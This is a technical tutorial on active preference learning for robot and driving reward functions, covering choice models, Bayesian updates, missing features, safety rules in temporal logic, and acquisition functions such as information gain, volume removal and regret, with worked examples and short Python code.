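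Asking people which feature matters to them can make a missing feature more harmful. The person who hates hard braking can't choose it because it isn't listed, and if they choose closeness instead, that one answer raises the learner's belief in the wrong explanation to 80%. A "something else" option would at least show that a feature is missing.

### Teaching the missing feature directly

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) lets a robot detect when it is missing a feature. The robot learns from physical corrections, such as a person pushing its arm away from a laptop. The model assumes that people produce a trajectory ξ with probability proportional to exp(β R(ξ)). Researchers usually fix β, but here the robot estimates it from the correction. If no weights on the known features explain the correction well, the estimate of β falls below a threshold and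 the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature. This method would not detect the problem in the first braking example, because closeness already explains the answers well.

The person teaches the feature by guiding the arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away. Bobu and colleagues call the resulting sequence of states a feature trace. Every earlier state in a trace should have a higher feature value than every later one, so a single movement yields many comparisons. A trace of 39 states, the average in their experiments, gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, and the robot then uses the original correction to estimate the feature's weight.

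Ten traces were enough to learn most of the six features tested on a seven-jointed Jaco arm. In three tasks with one unknown feature, the resulting rewards were closer to the true rewards than those that deep inverse reinforcement learning produced from full demonstrations. This held at every amount of data tested. Twelve people then taught three features each in a simulator. Their features were less accurate than an expert's but still produced better rewards than the demonstrations did.

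All twelve participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Recognising which feature is missing may be harder, and a person may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. Ten guided movements also take more effort than ten clicks.

### Putting preferences inside a safety rule

None of these methods prevents the learner from concluding that someone likes dangerous driving. In *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues begin with a rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. Their rule for a pedestrian crossing requires the car to keep a distance of at least 2 from the pedestrian at all times and eventually to stop. It also limits acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

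A drive satisfies each part of the rule by some margin, which is negative if the drive breaks that part. For parts joined by "and", the drive's score is its smallest margin after multiplying each by a positive weight. The learner estimates these weights from comparisons. Here is a made-up example with two parts:

| Drive | Distance margin | Acceleration margin | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (1, 5) |
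|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | −0.5 | 8 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Someone with equal weights prefers B. With weights of 1 and 5, only the distance margin affects the scores of A and B, and A scores higher. Drive C breaks the distance rule, so its score is negative under any positive weights and can never be higher than that of A or B. The guarantee covers only what the rule states, so it would not protect a cyclist the rule doesn't mention.

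Professional racing drivers recorded 17 rule-abiding drives for each of two scenarios, the crossing and an overtaking manoeuvre. With simulated users, the learner needed a median of ten answers to reach 99% confidence in one set of weights when the questions were well chosen, and about 25 when they were random. Eleven people then answered up to 12 questions per scenario in a driving simulator. The learned weights agreed with 94% of those answers and 79% of the answers to three new questions per scenario. One of the three compared the drives that the learner ranked highest and lowest, so its answer was probably easier to predict than the answer for a typical pair. Karagulle and colleagues leave it to future work to connect the learned formula to a controller that drives the car.

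### Features that earlier teaching left open

Demonstrations can also fail to teach the robot about a feature that is already on its list. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and ignore a nearby laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) detect this in *Robots That Know What to Ask* by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. The cup's tilt will barely vary, while the distance to the laptop will vary widely. Because some features naturally vary more than others, the method compares each feature's variation with simulations in which a policy either pursued or ignored that feature. A feature may also vary widely because the person doesn't care about it, so the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations.

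*Asking Smarter Questions* replaces those extra demonstrations with preference queries. It sorts the features into three groups and builds its starting belief, or informed prior, accordingly:

- For well-taught features, it keeps the estimate and uncertainty from the demonstrations.
- For underspecified features, it discards the estimate and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- For irrelevant features, it concentrates the weights near zero. A language model votes ten times on whether each feature matters, and a larger majority for "irrelevant" gives a tighter concentration.

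Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the underspecified features. An acquisition function such as information gain automatically favours pairs of trajectories that differ in those features. When the robot also explains its uncertainty and asks the person to focus on them, the choice model includes only those features.

In the simulations, a Jaco arm carried a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors, and the simulated demonstrations left one or two relevant features underspecified. Averaged over 20 such cases, the informed prior beat standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, measured by the true reward of the trajectories the learner ranked highest. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions. Sorting mistakes hurt performance at first, because the learner discarded good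 information whenever it labelled a well-taught feature as underspecified.

In simulations with one underspecified feature, directing attention helped early on, but performance later declined. Answers about the laptop alone show that the person wants distance from it, but not how much tilt they would accept in exchange. The weight vector's length can't exceed 1, so as the laptop's weight grew, the others had to shrink.

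In a study with 12 people, both the informed prior and the explanations improved the learned reward after ten questions, and using both worked best. But the researchers gave the learner the correct sorting of features and used a simulated demonstrator, so the study didn't test the full process.

### What a richer reward model costs

A linear learner computes a trajectory's reward with one weighted sum per sampled set of weights, so scoring thousands of possible questions takes little computation. A Gaussian process has no short list of weights to sample. Bıyık and colleagues derived a formula that avoids repeated sampling, but choosing one question from a set of 1,000 trajectories still took over 80 seconds on average. A variant that fixes one of the two trajectories as the current favourite took 0.12 seconds, though it learns less about the rest of the reward function. The matrix K also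 gains two rows with every question, and standard methods take about eight times as long to invert a matrix twice the size.

Neural networks have far more parameters, and Bıyık and colleagues say that fully neural rewards typically need tens of thousands of comparisons. The driving study needed only 100 per person because it kept the hand-written features and added just one learned feature.

For someone who will answer ten or twenty questions, a weighted sum is therefore a sensible starting point if the features are good. A Gaussian process makes sense when there are few features and people are likely to favour middling values. If a feature is missing, the person has to name it or demonstrate it. Researchers can look for missing features by showing people the behaviour that the learned reward ranks highest, preferably in situations unlike those in the questions. The person who hates hard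 braking could then point out that the car swings wide for no good reason.

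## Modelling the person's choice and updating the estimate

Without a choice model, the learner would have to treat every answer as certain, and one mistaken answer could permanently rule out the person's true weights.

The usual choice model is the softmax model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model when there are only two options. It gives each option a strength of exp(β R), where R is the option's reward, and the chance of picking an option is its share of the total strength:

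P(A) = exp(β R_A) / (exp(β R_A) + exp(β R_B))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(β R_A) leaves only the gap between the two rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, that gap is w · ψ, where ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B) is the feature difference (ΔΦ in the driving example). The model becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w · ψ)).

The parameter β measures how consistently the person picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they pick the higher-reward option almost every time. At β = 1, they have a 73% chance of picking it when the reward gap is 1 and a 95% chance when the gap is 3.

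The same softmax formula follows if the person senses each reward with a random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution and picks whichever reward seems larger. Normally distributed errors give the probit model, which the mini-golf study used. The two models nearly agree close to a tie and differ more when one option is clearly better. If they match near a tie, a person facing a reward gap of 5 picks the worse option 0.7% of the time under softmax and less than 0.2% under probit, so a surprising answer changes a probit learner's estimate more.

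### What answers can't reveal about the weights

Error-free answers depend only on the sign of w · ψ, so they can reveal the direction of w but not its length. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore restrict w to the unit ball, the set of vectors with length at most 1. This keeps every possible direction and lets the learner start with a uniform belief over a finite region.

When people make mistakes, the length of w does affect their answers, but only through the product βw, so doubling w has the same effect as doubling β. We therefore can't tell from the answers whether someone has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has mild preferences and chooses carefully. Researchers usually fix β, often at 1, and the length of w then also determines how random the predicted answers are. If w has length 0.1, they are nearly random whichever direction it points.

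A uniform prior over the ball favours longer weight vectors. With d features, only 1/2ᵈ of the ball's volume lies within half its radius, so with four features the prior probability that the length exceeds 0.5 is about 94%. An appendix to *Asking Easy Questions* suggests learning β from the answers as well, which makes the choice of feature units matter less.

### One update, worked through

Route A is 1.0 km long, with 0.5 km on grass. Route B is 1.5 km long and avoids grass. The features are total distance and distance on grass, so ψ = (−0.5, 0.5). Suppose there are three candidate weight vectors, equally likely at the start, and β = 1.

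| Weights (distance, grass) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance of choosing A | Belief after the answer "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| (−1, −2) | −2.0 | −1.5 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| (−1, −4) | −3.0 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

The person picks B. Under the three candidates, that answer had probabilities of 0.38, 0.62 and 0.82, which add up to 1.82. The starting probabilities were equal, so they cancel, and dividing each of the three numbers by 1.82 gives the last column.

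These weight vectors lie outside the unit ball because the example fixes the distance weight at −1 instead of limiting the vectors' length. Dividing them all by 4.12, the length of the longest, and setting β to 4.12 would bring them inside without changing any predictions. Shrinking each vector separately to length 1 while leaving β at 1 would change the model and give a final belief of 0.25, 0.36 and 0.39.

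The update depends a good deal on the assumed β. At β = 5 the same answer gives 0.04, 0.46 and 0.50, which almost eliminates the first candidate, while at β = 0.1 it gives 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35. A learner that overestimates β can almost eliminate the correct candidate after one careless click, while one that underestimates it asks many more questions than necessary.

Even a perfectly consistent person's answer to this question couldn't separate the last two candidates, since both prefer B. Lengthening detour B to 2.5 km would separate them, because the candidate with a grass weight of −2 would then prefer A and the one with −4 would still prefer B. Suppose the learner asks this second question and the person answers "A". At β = 1, the belief becomes 0.31, 0.39 and 0.31. The middle candidate is now the most probable, as it should be, but after two sensible answers the belief is only slightly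 more certain than at the start.

Each further answer also multiplies the belief by the probability of that answer given the person's weights. This assumes that an answer depends only on the current question and the person's weights, not on what they have already seen or said.

### From three candidates to a continuous belief

The weights are continuous, so the learner can't list every possible value in a table. Even a grid with 100 values for each of four weights would have 100 million cells. The learner instead samples weight vectors in proportion to its belief in them, and it replaces every average over the belief with an average over the sample.

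The Metropolis algorithm produces such a sample with a random walk. At each step it proposes a w′ near the current w and moves there if w′ is more plausible. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the belief in w′ divided by the belief in w, and if it stays, it counts w again. After the answer "B" above, a walk among the three candidates would always accept a proposed move from (−1, −2) to (−1, −4), but would accept the reverse only 0.62/0.82 = 76% of the time. Because the algorithm uses only the ratio of beliefs, the learner doesn't need to compute the constant that makes the belief add up to one.

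In Python, with one row of `psi` for each answer (chosen features minus rejected features) and `d` features, the core is short:

```python
def log_belief(w):
    if np.linalg.norm(w) > 1:
        return -np.inf                     # outside the unit ball
    return -np.logaddexp(0, -beta * psi @ w).sum()

w, samples = np.zeros(d), []
for _ in range(20000):
    new = w + 0.2 * np.random.randn(d)
    if np.log(np.random.rand()) < log_belief(new) - log_belief(w):
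        w = new
    samples.append(w)
```

The step size of 0.2 is a guess. Steps that are too large mostly land at implausible points, and tiny steps take a very long time to cover the ball. Bıyık and Sadigh use 1,000 sampled vectors and an adaptive version, which adjusts its steps to the shape of the sample so far.

Sadigh and colleagues use a log-concave belief, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. This helps because the plausible weights don't form separate regions where a random walk could get stuck.

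To speed up sampling further, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the softmax probability of the observed answer with

min(1, exp(g)),

where g is the reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. Weights that agree with the answer all score 1, and weights that disagree lose score exponentially. The result is 1 + exp(−|g|) times the softmax value, so it is too high by a factor of between 1 and 2. It is also no longer a true probability, since the values for the two possible answers add up to more than one.

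In the route example, the shortcut gives 0.23, 0.38 and 0.38. The answer still counts as evidence against the possibility that the person ignores grass, but the shortcut doesn't distinguish between the other two possibilities because both agree with the answer. Bıyık and Sadigh's convergence guarantee does not account for the shortcut's error. Palan and colleagues use the same shortcut.

### "About equal"

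A person who sees no difference between two clips still has to pick one, and the learner then treats a guess as a preference. *Asking Easy Questions* adds an "About Equal" button and a threshold δ, the smallest difference the person can perceive. With g now standing for R_A − R_B, and β = 1:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − g))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + g))

P(equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

The three probabilities add up to one, and setting δ = 0 gives the ordinary softmax model. The paper's simulations use δ = 1. With this setting, a person presses the button 46% of the time when there is an exact tie and 10% of the time when the gap is 3.

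The "about equal" button also gives information about how large a difference the person sees between the options, which a forced choice reveals only indirectly. If the person in the route example had pressed it, the belief would have become 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26. The strongest dislike of grass becomes less likely because someone who felt that way would probably have noticed a clear difference.

In simulations, the "about equal" option consistently reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. To find out why, the researchers reran the tests and threw away every "about equal" response. Learning got worse on Driver, Tosser and Fetch and barely changed on the linear system, so the responses themselves were useful on at least the first three tasks. In another test, each of 100 simulated users had their own δ between 0 and 2, which the learner didn't know. This learner did worse than one that knew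 δ but better than one that forced users to choose.

A slider also lets people say how much better one option is. Bıyık explains the gain geometrically. An error-free choice shows which side of a plane the weights lie on, while an error-free slider position short of the end shows a plane that they lie on.

### Best-of-K questions and rankings

The softmax model extends directly to questions with K options. The chance of picking option k is

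P(k) = exp(β R_k) / (exp(β R₁) + … + exp(β R_K)).

For a full ranking, the Plackett–Luce model treats the person as making this choice repeatedly. They pick a favourite, set it aside, pick a favourite from the rest, and so on. If ξ₁ is their first choice and ξ_K their last, then

P(ranking) = ∏ᵢ exp(β R(ξᵢ)) / (exp(β R(ξᵢ)) + … + exp(β R(ξ_K))).

If we add a route C to the example, 1.2 km long with 0.2 km on grass, someone with weights (−1, −2) picks B as the best of the three 40% of the time. They then prefer C to A 60% of the time, so they give the ranking B, C, A 24% of the time. For someone with weights (−1, 0), the figures are 25%, 45% and 11%. Seeing only that B was chosen therefore multiplies the odds of the first weights over the second by 1.6, while the full ranking would multiply them by 2.1 instead.

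Palan and colleagues compared ranking all the options with picking the best one, using sets of three and five options on Driver and Lunar Lander. Rankings taught the learner more in every case, and a ranking of three taught it as much as picking the best of five. But the users were simulated and didn't get tired. A real person has to watch and remember all the clips, and ranking five is more work than picking one.

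The formula also has a known weakness when options resemble each other. If A and B have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. Adding a near-copy of B lowers A's chance to a third, although a person torn between A and B would presumably still pick A about half the time. When a question offers many options, they therefore need to be clearly different from each other.

### Starting from demonstrations

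Comparisons are slow at finding the rough region in which a person's weights lie. DemPref, short for "demonstrations and preferences", has the person show the robot the task first. Palan and colleagues introduced the method, and Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, developed it further. The starting belief over the unit ball is proportional to

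exp(β_D w · (Φ(ξ₁) + … + Φ(ξ_L))),

where ξ₁ to ξ_L are the demonstrations and β_D says how far to trust them. Most of the experiments set β_D to 0.02, so an awkward demonstration can't overwhelm the answers that follow.

A full model would divide by a sum over everything the person could have shown. This formula omits that sum, even though it depends on w. Suppose someone demonstrates route B. All three candidates give B the same reward of −1.5, so the demonstration doesn't change the belief, even though going half a kilometre out of the way to avoid grass is evidence about the person's preferences. Centring the features on the average of the two routes changes this result, though it has no effect on comparisons. With β_D = 1, the same demonstration then raises the probability of the strongest dislike of grass to 51%.

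In simulations, one demonstration followed by ten questions achieved the same alignment as 30 questions alone on Driver, 35 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Fetch. On Fetch, three demonstrations did worse than one. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce on Fetch and several poor ones make the learner confident in the wrong region.

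Collecting demonstrations before comparisons lets the robot use what it learned from them to choose better questions. The demonstrations lose nothing by coming first, because the robot doesn't choose what the person demonstrates, so a demonstration contains the same information whenever it arrives. Bıyık and colleagues present a theorem that this order is at least as informative as the reverse. The proof is sound for a single question but less secure for a series, because the learner picks questions one at a time, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed to come close to the best series.

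Across four tasks with 100 random reward functions each, alignment was consistently but only slightly higher when the demonstration came first. This order is worth following because it takes no extra effort. Leaving the demonstration out lowered alignment far more than placing it later did, especially during the early questions.

Fifteen people then trained a physical Fetch robot to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle and keeping its arm low. They used DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions, and inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations. They judged the DemPref robot better at the task and would rather use DemPref again. Several robots trained on demonstrations alone never reached for the target because they had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, which was closer in one of the test scenes. However, people didn't find DemPref easier, and some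 complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each question. Nobody trained a robot with questions alone, so the evidence that the demonstration itself helps comes from the simulations.

Palan and colleagues also tried including the demonstration in the questions. The person ranks it alongside two new trajectories, and the top-ranked of the three is carried into the next question. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. With a poor demonstration on Lunar Lander, ten of these questions were about as effective as 20 ordinary ones.

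### Where the model goes wrong

The softmax model assumes that a person has one set of weights and that everything else is random error. But a driver who is usually timid may drive aggressively when late. Suppose someone ignores grass half the time, with weights (−1, 0), and hates it the other half, with weights (−1, −4). They choose route A 40% of the time, as would someone with a steady grass weight of −1.8. A learner that assumes a single set of weights will settle on a compromise like this, which matches neither of the person's actual sets of weights.

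Myers and colleagues replace the single set of weights with a mixture of M sets. Each answer comes from one of these sets, with unknown shares α₁ to α_M, and the learner estimates the weights and the shares together. The same method covers answers pooled from several people. Pairwise comparisons aren't enough for this method, because different mixtures can predict the same answers to every pair. Rankings of K trajectories are enough if M is at most ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ! is the factorial. By this bound, rankings of six trajectories are enough for two sets of weights, and rankings of eight are enough for up to six sets, though ranking even six trajectories is a lot to ask of a person.

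Bıyık's dissertation describes another way to model moods that depend on what has just happened. Each question starts with a scene that sets the context, followed by a choice between two ways of continuing it and then another choice that carries on from the first. The learner estimates two sets of weights and how the person switches between them. It recovered both with simulated users, but with real drivers it found no significant difference between the two sets for any individual, so either their preferences were steady or the scenes didn't change their mood.

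People also make systematic errors. Bıyık cites experiments in which people were consistently too cautious or too bold under risk, depending on what they stood to gain or lose. Collecting more answers averages out random errors, but it doesn't remove these biases, and it makes the learner more confident in a biased estimate.

Using a single β for all questions is another simplification, since a person may be sure about speed but unsure about lane position. Info-Synth, a newer query-synthesis method, uses a choice model that takes confidence into account. *Asking Easy Questions* acknowledges that its method depends on how accurately it models the person, and proposes fitting that model to each user. In its user study, participants instead ranked the features in plain language before the first question, to encourage them to judge every pair by the same standard.

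## Measuring how much a question would teach

Before asking a question, the learner can predict how likely each answer is and how that answer would change its belief. An acquisition function combines these predictions into one score per question, and the learner asks the question with the highest score. The two best-known scores, volume removal and information gain, can lead it to choose completely different questions.

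### Volume removal

Without the final rescaling in Bayes' rule, the learner's total belief would shrink after every answer, and this shrinkage is the "volume" that the answer removes. Sadigh and colleagues look for the question that removes the most. As Bıyık and Sadigh write it, the score of a question is

min( E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] ),

where E is the average over the current belief. Taking the smaller value prepares the learner for the less useful of the two answers.

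*Asking Easy Questions* instead weights each answer by its predicted probability. Let p̄(q) be the average of P(q | w) over M weight vectors sampled from the belief. The learner expects answer q with probability p̄(q), and that answer removes 1 − p̄(q) of the volume, so the expected amount is

volume removal = Σ_q p̄(q) (1 − p̄(q)) = 1 − Σ_q p̄(q)².

When a question has two options, both versions reach their maximum of 0.5 if the learner predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either one. Both rank all other questions by how close the predicted odds are to 50:50.

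### Information gain

Information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With the same sampled weights, the formula is

information gain = (1/M) Σ_w Σ_q P(q | w) log₂( P(q | w) / p̄(q) ).

The ratio compares the probability of an answer for a person with weights w to its average probability. If the two are equal for every w, all the logarithms are zero and the learner gains no information from the answer.

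Suppose the learner has two equally likely candidates for the person's weights. Under both candidates, the person would answer "A" to one possible question 50% of the time. Another question would teach the learner more, because the person would answer "A" 95% of the time under one candidate and 5% of the time under the other.

| Question | Chance of "A", candidate 1 | Chance of "A", candidate 2 | Volume removal | Information gain |
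|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Telling | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.71 bits |

In both cases p̄ is 0.5 for each answer, so volume removal is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. For the telling question, each candidate contributes 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.5) = 0.88 − 0.17 = 0.71 bits. For the coin toss, each candidate contributes 0 bits, because every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0.

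Both scores take a few lines of Python, and computing them takes about the same amount of work:

```python
def scores(P):      # P[i, k]: chance that sampled weights i give answer k
    mean = P.mean(axis=0)
    volume = 1 - (mean ** 2).sum()
    info = (P * np.log2(P / mean)).sum(axis=1).mean()
    return volume, info
```

*Asking Easy Questions* gives a similar pair of questions and calls them equally good under volume removal. This is true of the sampled formula, but the paper's proof squares the probabilities for each w before averaging them, which would give the telling question a score of only 0.095 while the coin-toss question kept the top score.

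### The learner's uncertainty and the person's

Information gain also equals the difference between two entropies:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w).

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's weights, because the person doesn't answer this question with perfect reliability. A good question is therefore one whose answer the learner can't predict but the person can give with confidence. Volume removal measures only the first term.

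Suppose a robot is learning how fast a person would like it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the person's favourite. *Asking Easy Questions* points out that volume removal would lead the robot to ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. This question splits the range in half, but nobody could see the difference between the two speeds.

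The earlier route question shows how much the person's reliability matters. Route A is short and crosses grass, while route B is longer and avoids it. The three candidate grass weights are 0, −2 and −4.

| β | Learner's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 bits | 0.87 bits | 0.10 bits | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.92 bits | 0.26 bits | 0.66 bits | 0.44 |

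The same question teaches the learner more than six times as much when the person answers more consistently, yet its volume-removal score falls slightly. The table also shows that a wrong choice model can make the learner overestimate how much a question would teach. If the learner assumes β = 5 and the person's β is 1, it predicts 0.66 bits from an answer that can provide only about 0.10.

If the person picks B, the learner can next ask about a longer detour of 2.5 km or repeat the question. At β = 5, the longer detour is worth 0.63 bits and the repeat only 0.17. At β = 1, both are worth about 0.09 bits, because the model assumes that errors in repeated answers are independent, so a second answer helps average out mistakes. A real person would probably remember the question and repeat their answer, so the learner should avoid repeats even when they score well.

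### Why identical clips get the top score

If a question shows the same trajectory K times, the softmax model gives each option a probability of 1/K whatever the weights are, so every p̄(q) is 1/K and the volume-removal score is 1 − 1/K. No question can score higher, because the values p̄(q) always add up to 1 and the sum of their squares is smallest, at K × (1/K)² = 1/K, when they are all equal. The question therefore gets the maximum volume-removal score even though its answer teaches nothing about the weights and its information gain is 0, the lowest possible value.

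Volume removal nevertheless worked in the experiments that introduced it. *Asking Easy Questions* attributes this to the difficulty of the optimisation. The score has many local maxima when the learner searches over continuous controls, so the search usually stops at one of those instead of the global maximum, and the question it finds there may well be informative.

Bıyık and Sadigh's approximation of the choice model, min(1, exp(g)), may also have helped. If a question's two clips are identical, both answers get a "probability" of 1, so neither removes any volume and the score is 0. Suppose two equally likely candidates have opposite preferences, each with a reward gap of g. If the learner also scores questions with the approximation, the score is ½(1 − exp(−g)), which is 0.32 for a gap of 1 and 0.475 for a gap of 3. The approximation thus restores a preference for clear differences that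 the exact formula lacks.

With an "about equal" button, identical clips are no longer the best question by volume removal, but they still score higher than many useful ones. When δ = 1, a person comparing two identical clips has a 46% chance of pressing the button and a 27% chance of choosing each clip. This gives a volume-removal score of 0.64, just below the maximum of 0.67 for three possible answers.

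### How the two scores compared in simulation

*Asking Easy Questions* tested both scores on the linear system, Driver, Tosser and Fetch reaching. For each task, the researchers drew 100 sets of true reward weights at random and simulated a user who answered according to the softmax model. They generated 500,000 candidate questions from random actions, and each method picked the highest-scoring one at every turn. Both methods searched the same candidates exhaustively, so neither could benefit by chance from an optimiser missing the highest-scoring question.

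Information gain reached higher alignment than volume removal for the same number of questions on all four tasks, with or without the "about equal" option. The option helped volume removal a lot, but not enough to match information gain. The researchers repeated the comparison with continuous optimisation on every task except Fetch, and information gain again did better.

The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers (choosing the option with the lower true reward) under information gain. The difference was largest in the early questions, when the learner has the least information and a mistake can send its estimate in the wrong direction. Random questions led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain, while volume removal led to clearly more. This fits the theory, because volume removal favors questions with nearly equal options, which random sampling would produce only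 occasionally.

These tests favour information gain in one respect, because the simulated users followed exactly the choice model that the learner assumed, so its estimate of how hard each question was for them was always right. Real people may not follow that model, although participants in a user study also found the questions easier. In a later journal article, Bıyık and colleagues mention a different drawback, which other researchers found in 2021. Easy questions can make people think the robot hasn't learned something that it already has.

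### What a one-step strategy can guarantee

Both methods choose the best next question without planning further ahead. Golovin and Krause (2010) prove in *Adaptive Submodularity* that this greedy approach is competitive with the best strategy that adapts to the answers, if the problem has a form of diminishing returns in which the expected benefit of a question never rises as more answers come in.

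Sadigh and colleagues applied this idea to volume removal. Their greedy learner removes at least 63% as much volume as the best adaptive strategy when both ask the same number of questions, and at least 95% as much when the greedy learner asks three times as many. In general, for any ε between 0 and 1, it removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions.

Bıyık and Sadigh list what such a proof leaves out. It ignores errors from sampling the questions and the weights, from the non-convex optimisation and from the shortcut in the choice model. It also assumes that people really answer as the softmax model predicts. Some of these assumptions are easier to meet than others:

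- A finite set of questions makes an exact search possible, but the guarantee then compares the learner only with the best strategy for that set. If the set contains no question that separates two features, the guarantee is still valid and the learner still can't separate them.
- More sampled weights reduce the sampling error at the cost of computing time. The 2019 simulations used just 100 samples.
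- More computing doesn't help if the choice model is wrong. The learner then removes volume in the wrong places, and the guarantee has nothing to say about where the belief ends up.

A more basic problem is that a question can remove volume without teaching anything. A question with two identical clips halves the belief in every weight vector, and rescaling then restores the original belief exactly. Ten such questions remove 99.9% of the volume before rescaling, which is the most that any ten two-option questions can remove on average. Bıyık and colleagues accept in the journal article that the bound "does not say much about the learning performance".

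For information gain, *Asking Easy Questions* stated a guarantee of the same form, but the journal article no longer includes it. Information gain has diminishing returns only on average over the possible answers, and a particular answer can make the next question more informative. Suppose a learner puts 90% of its belief on candidate 1 and 5% each on candidates 2 and 3, and the person never makes mistakes. A question that separates candidate 2 from the other two has an information gain of 0.29 bits. If an unexpected answer to another question rules out candidate 1, the gain rises to 1 bit.

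Greedy information gain measures the right quantity, but there is no proof that it comes close to the best series of questions, so the support for it comes from experiments. Volume removal has such a proof but measures the wrong quantity.

### When to stop

Every question costs the person some time and attention. *Asking Easy Questions* gives each question Q a cost c(Q), in the same units as information, and has the learner pick the question with the largest value of

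information gain − c(Q).

If even the best question has a negative value, the learner stops.

The argument for this rule relies on returns diminishing on average. A series of questions can't teach the learner more than the sum of what each would teach if asked now. So if every question costs more than it would teach now, every series does too. Conversely, if some question would teach at least as much as it costs, asking it and then stopping does no harm on average.

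The proof assumes that the later questions are fixed in advance, but a real learner chooses them after seeing the earlier answers. In the example with three candidates, suppose each question costs 0.5 bits. The most informative question separates candidate 1 from the other two and gains 0.47 bits on average, so its net value is −0.03 bits and under the rule the learner stops. But the learner could ask it and continue only if the answer rules out candidate 1, which has a 10% chance. The next question would then gain 1 bit at a cost of 0.5. The whole plan is worth −0.03 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02 bits, which is slightly better than stopping. The rule is therefore a sensible guide but not strictly optimal, contrary to the paper's theorem.

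It is also hard to say how many bits a minute of somebody's time is worth. In the simulations, the researchers used a cost with an adjustable constant ε:

c(Q) = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference).

This gives a question a lower cost if the two trajectories differ mainly in one feature, which should make it easier to interpret. To set ε, the researchers ran 100 simulated users and found the value for each at which the rule would have stopped the questions once alignment had levelled off. They then tested the average of these values on 100 new users. On all four tasks, the learner stopped close to the point where total information minus cost was highest, and a constant cost for every question gave similar results. Without simulated users whose true weights are known, a designer would need another way to choose ε.

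### Asking only about what changes behaviour

Information gain counts every bit the learner gains about the weights, including bits that make no difference to what the robot does. If the robot can only take route A or route B, then B is better for anyone whose grass weight is below −1, whether the weight is −2 or −4. But if the learner's questions can include other routes, a learner that maximises information gain will still ask questions to distinguish −2 from −4.

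Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) show in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* that many different weights lead to practically the same drive. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors for Driver and compared each with a user's true weights. The errors in the weights spread evenly over the whole range, but the errors in the resulting drives clustered around a few values.

They therefore score questions by regret. In their notation each path has a cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed. Let P be the best path for weights w_P, and Q the best path for weights w_Q. The regret of choosing P when w_Q is true is

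r(w_P, w_Q) = cost of P under w_Q / cost of Q under w_Q.

The learner adds the regret in both directions, multiplies the sum by its belief in w_P and in w_Q, and shows the person the pair of paths with the highest result. The person therefore compares two behaviours that could each plausibly be the best, and mistaking one for the other would lead to high regret.

In the route example, a robot that takes A when the grass weight is −4 has a path cost of 3.0 instead of 1.5, a ratio of 2. If it takes B when the person doesn't mind grass, the cost is 1.5 instead of 1.0, a ratio of 1.5. The ratios for this pair of candidates sum to 3.5. For the candidates with grass weights of −2 and −4, B is the best path in both cases, so both ratios are 1 and confusing the two candidates adds no cost.

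As written, the ratio formula has a version of the identical-clips problem. Suppose the person has picked B once, and the learner assumes that people answer correctly 85% of the time, as Wilde and colleagues did. The candidates with weights of −2 and −4 then have a probability of 46% each, and the pair scores 0.46 × 0.46 × 2 = 0.42. The pair with weights of 0 and −4 scores 0.08 × 0.46 × 3.5 = 0.13. The highest-scoring question would therefore show route B twice. Subtracting 1 from each ratio fixes this, since two identical paths then have zero regret. For the driving tasks, where the reward can't serve directly as a cost, Wilde and colleagues used a different definition of regret that already gives identical paths a regret of zero.

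The comparison of regret with information gain ran over ten questions, with 200 simulated users per task. The tasks were Driver, an extended version of Driver with additional features such as acceleration and minimum speed, and a navigation task in which a mobile robot had to learn how much a user liked or disliked each of 18 areas on a map. Path error is the extra cost of the learned path as a fraction of the lowest possible cost.

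| Task | Path error, information gain | Path error, regret | Correct answers, information gain | Correct answers, regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Slightly lower at the end | Lower from question 2 to 8 | 84% | 94% |
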